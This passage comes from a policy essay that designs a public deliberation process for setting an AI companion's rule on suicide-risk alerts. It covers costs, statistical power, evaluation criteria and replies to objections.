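The third column shows whether the public asked for anything new, and the last column makes it harder to reverse a decision unnoticed. The organiser has to keep the log, because a developer could otherwise delete an embarrassing row along with the rule. Case studies of government responses like Ireland's give some support for publishing decisions, but the case for tracking the wording for a year afterwards rests on judgement.

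### Hours and cost

Participants spend 30 hours on the process: two online evenings learning the basics, two weekends in person, and the evening on the wording. Davies puts a citizens' assembly at 30 to 40 hours, a less formal community assembly at 4 to 16, and a community conversation at 1.5 to 3.

*How much does a citizens' assembly cost?*, by the British participation charity Involve, gives a cost of £150,000 to £750,000 for an assembly of 50 to 250 people. If the lowest cost is for the smallest assembly and the highest is for the largest, both come to £3,000 per person. At that rate, an assembly of 144 people would cost about £430,000. The other amounts in the table are rough estimates.

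| Choice | Cost | Main support |
|---|---|---|
| Named decision, published draft and deadline | Staff time | Case studies |
| Separate organiser and random sample of 144 | £430,000 | Case studies and sampling theory |
| Comparison group | £15,000 | Experiments |
| Four parallel groups | £40,000 | Case studies |
| Scenarios by participants and opposing experts | £30,000 | Experiments on stories, but judgement on the choice of authors |
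| Random assignment and testing of facilitators | £5,000 | Experiments |
| Minority statements | £5,000 | Judgement |
| Approval of the wording | £10,000 | Judgement and one case study |
| Public log | £10,000 | Judgement, with some case studies |
| Independent evaluation and follow-up | £60,000 | Judgement, with some case studies |
| **Total** | **£605,000** | |

Real assemblies have cost both more and less. The Scottish Government's *Citizens' Assembly of Scotland* gives a final cost of £938,000. The budget had been £1.37 million for six in-person meetings, but the pandemic reduced these to four. New America's *Dollars for Democracy* reports that a five-weekend assembly in Petaluma, California, cost $450,000. The city of Fort Collins, Colorado, budgeted only $150,000 for its assembly, but private support and donated staff time brought its value to nearly half a million dollars, so a developer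 that budgets $150,000 for a similar assembly would need similar support.

Moving everything online would save on travel, rooms and meals. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) describes a Stanford platform that runs groups of 8 to 15 people without a human moderator, by managing the speaking queue and privately prompting quiet participants. It reports that a randomised trial in Finland, apparently the one by Lindell and colleagues, found similar changes of opinion whether people met in person, by video with a human moderator or on the platform.

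These results are encouraging, though Gelauff and colleagues helped build the platform and the processes were much shorter. None of the 54 large deliberations they list scheduled more than 7.5 hours of discussion per person. Online sessions are also easy to miss. The 535 people assigned to rooms for 2.5 hours each in the 2025 forum on AI agents spent only 903 hours there in total, about two-thirds of the time scheduled. The platform's developers admit that they haven't been able to reproduce the friendliness of a shared meal, which may matter when strangers have to talk about suicide. The weekends therefore seem worth paying for in this case.

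### What the evaluation could detect

With an intraclass correlation of 0.1, the 144 deliberators count as about 69 independent people. Suppose opinion on a yes-or-no question is evenly divided. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference from the comparison group at the usual 5% significance level, the difference has to be at least

$$2.8 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.25}{69} + \frac{0.25}{144}} \approx 0.20$$

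or 20 percentage points. The true figure is slightly higher, because 12 groups are few and some people will drop out. Taking people's first answers into account would reduce it to about 16 points if these correlate at 0.6 with their last answers. Detecting a difference of 10 points without this adjustment would take about 610 people in 51 groups and as many again for comparison, at a cost of some £1.8 million for the deliberators alone.

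This design can therefore detect only large changes of opinion on a single question. If the groups end up eight points apart, the evaluators should say they don't know whether the discussion made a difference. Combining several questions into one score helps. If that score runs from 0 to 100 with a standard deviation of 25, the same design could detect a difference of about ten points.

In *Testing the Benefits of Public Deliberation*, Minozzi, Kennedy and colleagues (2023) had 402 Americans consider immigration policy. Some discussed it in small groups by text for up to an hour, some worked through the same material alone, and the rest could skip the material. The researchers combined 41 questions into nine scores, which let them detect effects of 3 to 10 points. Compared with the group that could skip the material, discussion raised scores by 5.8 points on average and working alone raised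 them by 3.3. Much of the difference between discussion and working alone came from how satisfied people were, how enthusiastic they felt and whether they thought they had changed their minds. On a factual quiz, people who worked alone did at least as well as those who discussed the issue.

A year after the developer's response, an independent evaluator asks both groups the same questions again and checks what happened to the rule. DemocracyNext's *Before the assembly* recommends surveying members anonymously and evaluating the final impact, with an independent evaluation for longer processes. The evaluator should publish in advance which results would count as failure.

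| Question | Evidence | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Did the public influence the rule? | The final rule, compared with the published draft | The developer accepts only proposals that were already in its draft |
| Does the companion follow the rule? | The same few hundred test conversations before and after the change | It breaks the new rule as often as before |
| Are users better off? | Correct and false alerts, and interviews with people who received or caused one | Most alerts are false and users stop mentioning suicidal thoughts |
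| Did opinions last? | Confidential answers from both groups | The groups differ at the end of the process but not a year later |

The third question is the hardest, because other things will change during the year. A developer could introduce the rule region by region in random order, which would give evaluators a comparison without withholding the rule from anyone for long. Goodspeed draws on planning research that distinguishes whether events match a plan from whether the plan influenced later choices. An evaluator needs to check both here.

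### Speed, expertise and safety limits

One objection is that this process is too slow. Recruitment would take about two months, the sessions two, the wording one and the developer's response two, for a total of about seven months. By then the developer may have released a new model.

But the developer doesn't have to wait. It can apply its draft rule from the first day and change it in an emergency, as long as it explains the change in the log. *Democratising AI alignment*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly suggests that companies keep limited emergency powers within values agreed beforehand, and that an independent board review how they use them. Its author has since lost much of their faith in the idea, partly because there may be so little time left and partly because companies seem unlikely to use public input meaningfully. The reply works for the companion, because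 people will still be confiding in chatbots in seven months, but not for a danger that someone has to stop this week.

Participants can learn about a subject during a public process, which partly answers another objection, that ordinary people don't know enough. Tanzanian policymakers privately doubted that subsistence farmers could discuss natural gas policy, but Sandefur and colleagues found that participants' knowledge improved and that the effects were similar at different levels of wealth and knowledge. CAST's *Citizens Climate Assemblies* (2021), a study of Britain's climate assembly, reports that members who began with minimal understanding backed far-reaching policies, often further-reaching than polls would suggest. Their support doesn't make the policies right, and the study also found that the assembly's design influenced its recommendations. Lay people can also make specific demands.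 According to the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*, members of one assembly wanted a legal requirement that any private company's access to Scottish health data benefit the public.

The better reply is that expertise can't settle the question. Suppose that, of a million users, 1,000 are in serious danger in a given week. A detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. The proportion of alerts that are correct is

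$$\frac{900}{900 + 9{,}990} \approx 8\%$$

so there are about 11 false alarms for every correct alert. Engineers can measure these numbers and doctors can say what a false alarm does to people. Neither has any special knowledge of how many false alarms one warning is worth. Participants do need somebody to explain the calculation, because most people would guess that a detector with a 1% error rate is nearly always right.

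The third objection is that safety limits should not be put to a vote, because a majority might remove a protection that other people need. This is partly correct. The developer should exclude its legal duties and firmest limits from the vote, and publish a list of them with reasons. It can also overrule a proposal that its experts consider dangerous. *Democratising AI alignment* would require a written justification whenever the developer does this, and the log has a column for it.

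But an alert could save one user and expose another to a violent partner, so safety concerns support both sides. A developer that declares the whole subject a safety matter is still choosing between these two people on its own. The parallel groups offer some protection against a careless majority, because the developer has to answer their statements however the vote went. That protection would be too weak if the developer had promised to adopt the winning option, which is a good reason to keep the process advisory on questions like this one.

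### With a month or a small budget

If the developer has only a month, which is too short for a postal lottery, the organiser can recruit 48 people through a survey company and have them meet online for ten hours, in six groups of eight. The opposing experts write all the scenarios, and two parallel groups replace the four. Even with a comparison group of 144 people, this process could detect only differences of about 29 points or more, so it should drop the comparison group and report arguments instead of percentages. It should keep the published draft, the deadline, the confidential vote and the log, because they take little time or money.

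A developer with little money has to reduce the size of the group first. Involve's *How much does a citizens' jury cost?* puts the cost at £60,000 to £200,000 and warns that a jury is too small to be even close to representative. Juries in Belfast and Jersey had 19 and 23 members. For the companion, a developer with £60,000 would probably do better to pay for the four parallel groups and spend the rest on a survey. The groups would reveal dangers the developer had missed, and the survey would show roughly how common each opinion was.

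The danger of a weak deliberation is that people may mistake it for a strong one. At the Women's Institute session, 31 people took part and 15 handed in a message for decision-makers, but the group had no time to discuss the messages. Davies presents the session as a trial and draws practical lessons from it, but a company could hold the same session and announce that it had deliberated with the public.

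An honest survey is better when people already know what they want, when they have no time to learn, or when the developer has already made its decision and only wants to know how users will react. A survey would be enough to decide how often the companion should remind users that alerts exist. It can also ask people to read two pages and weigh the drawbacks before answering. In the immigration experiment, working through the material alone produced more than half the average benefit of discussing it. The Tanzanian results suggest that reading may not change opinions, so the developer should describe the answers as what a thousand people thought after reading for ten minutes.
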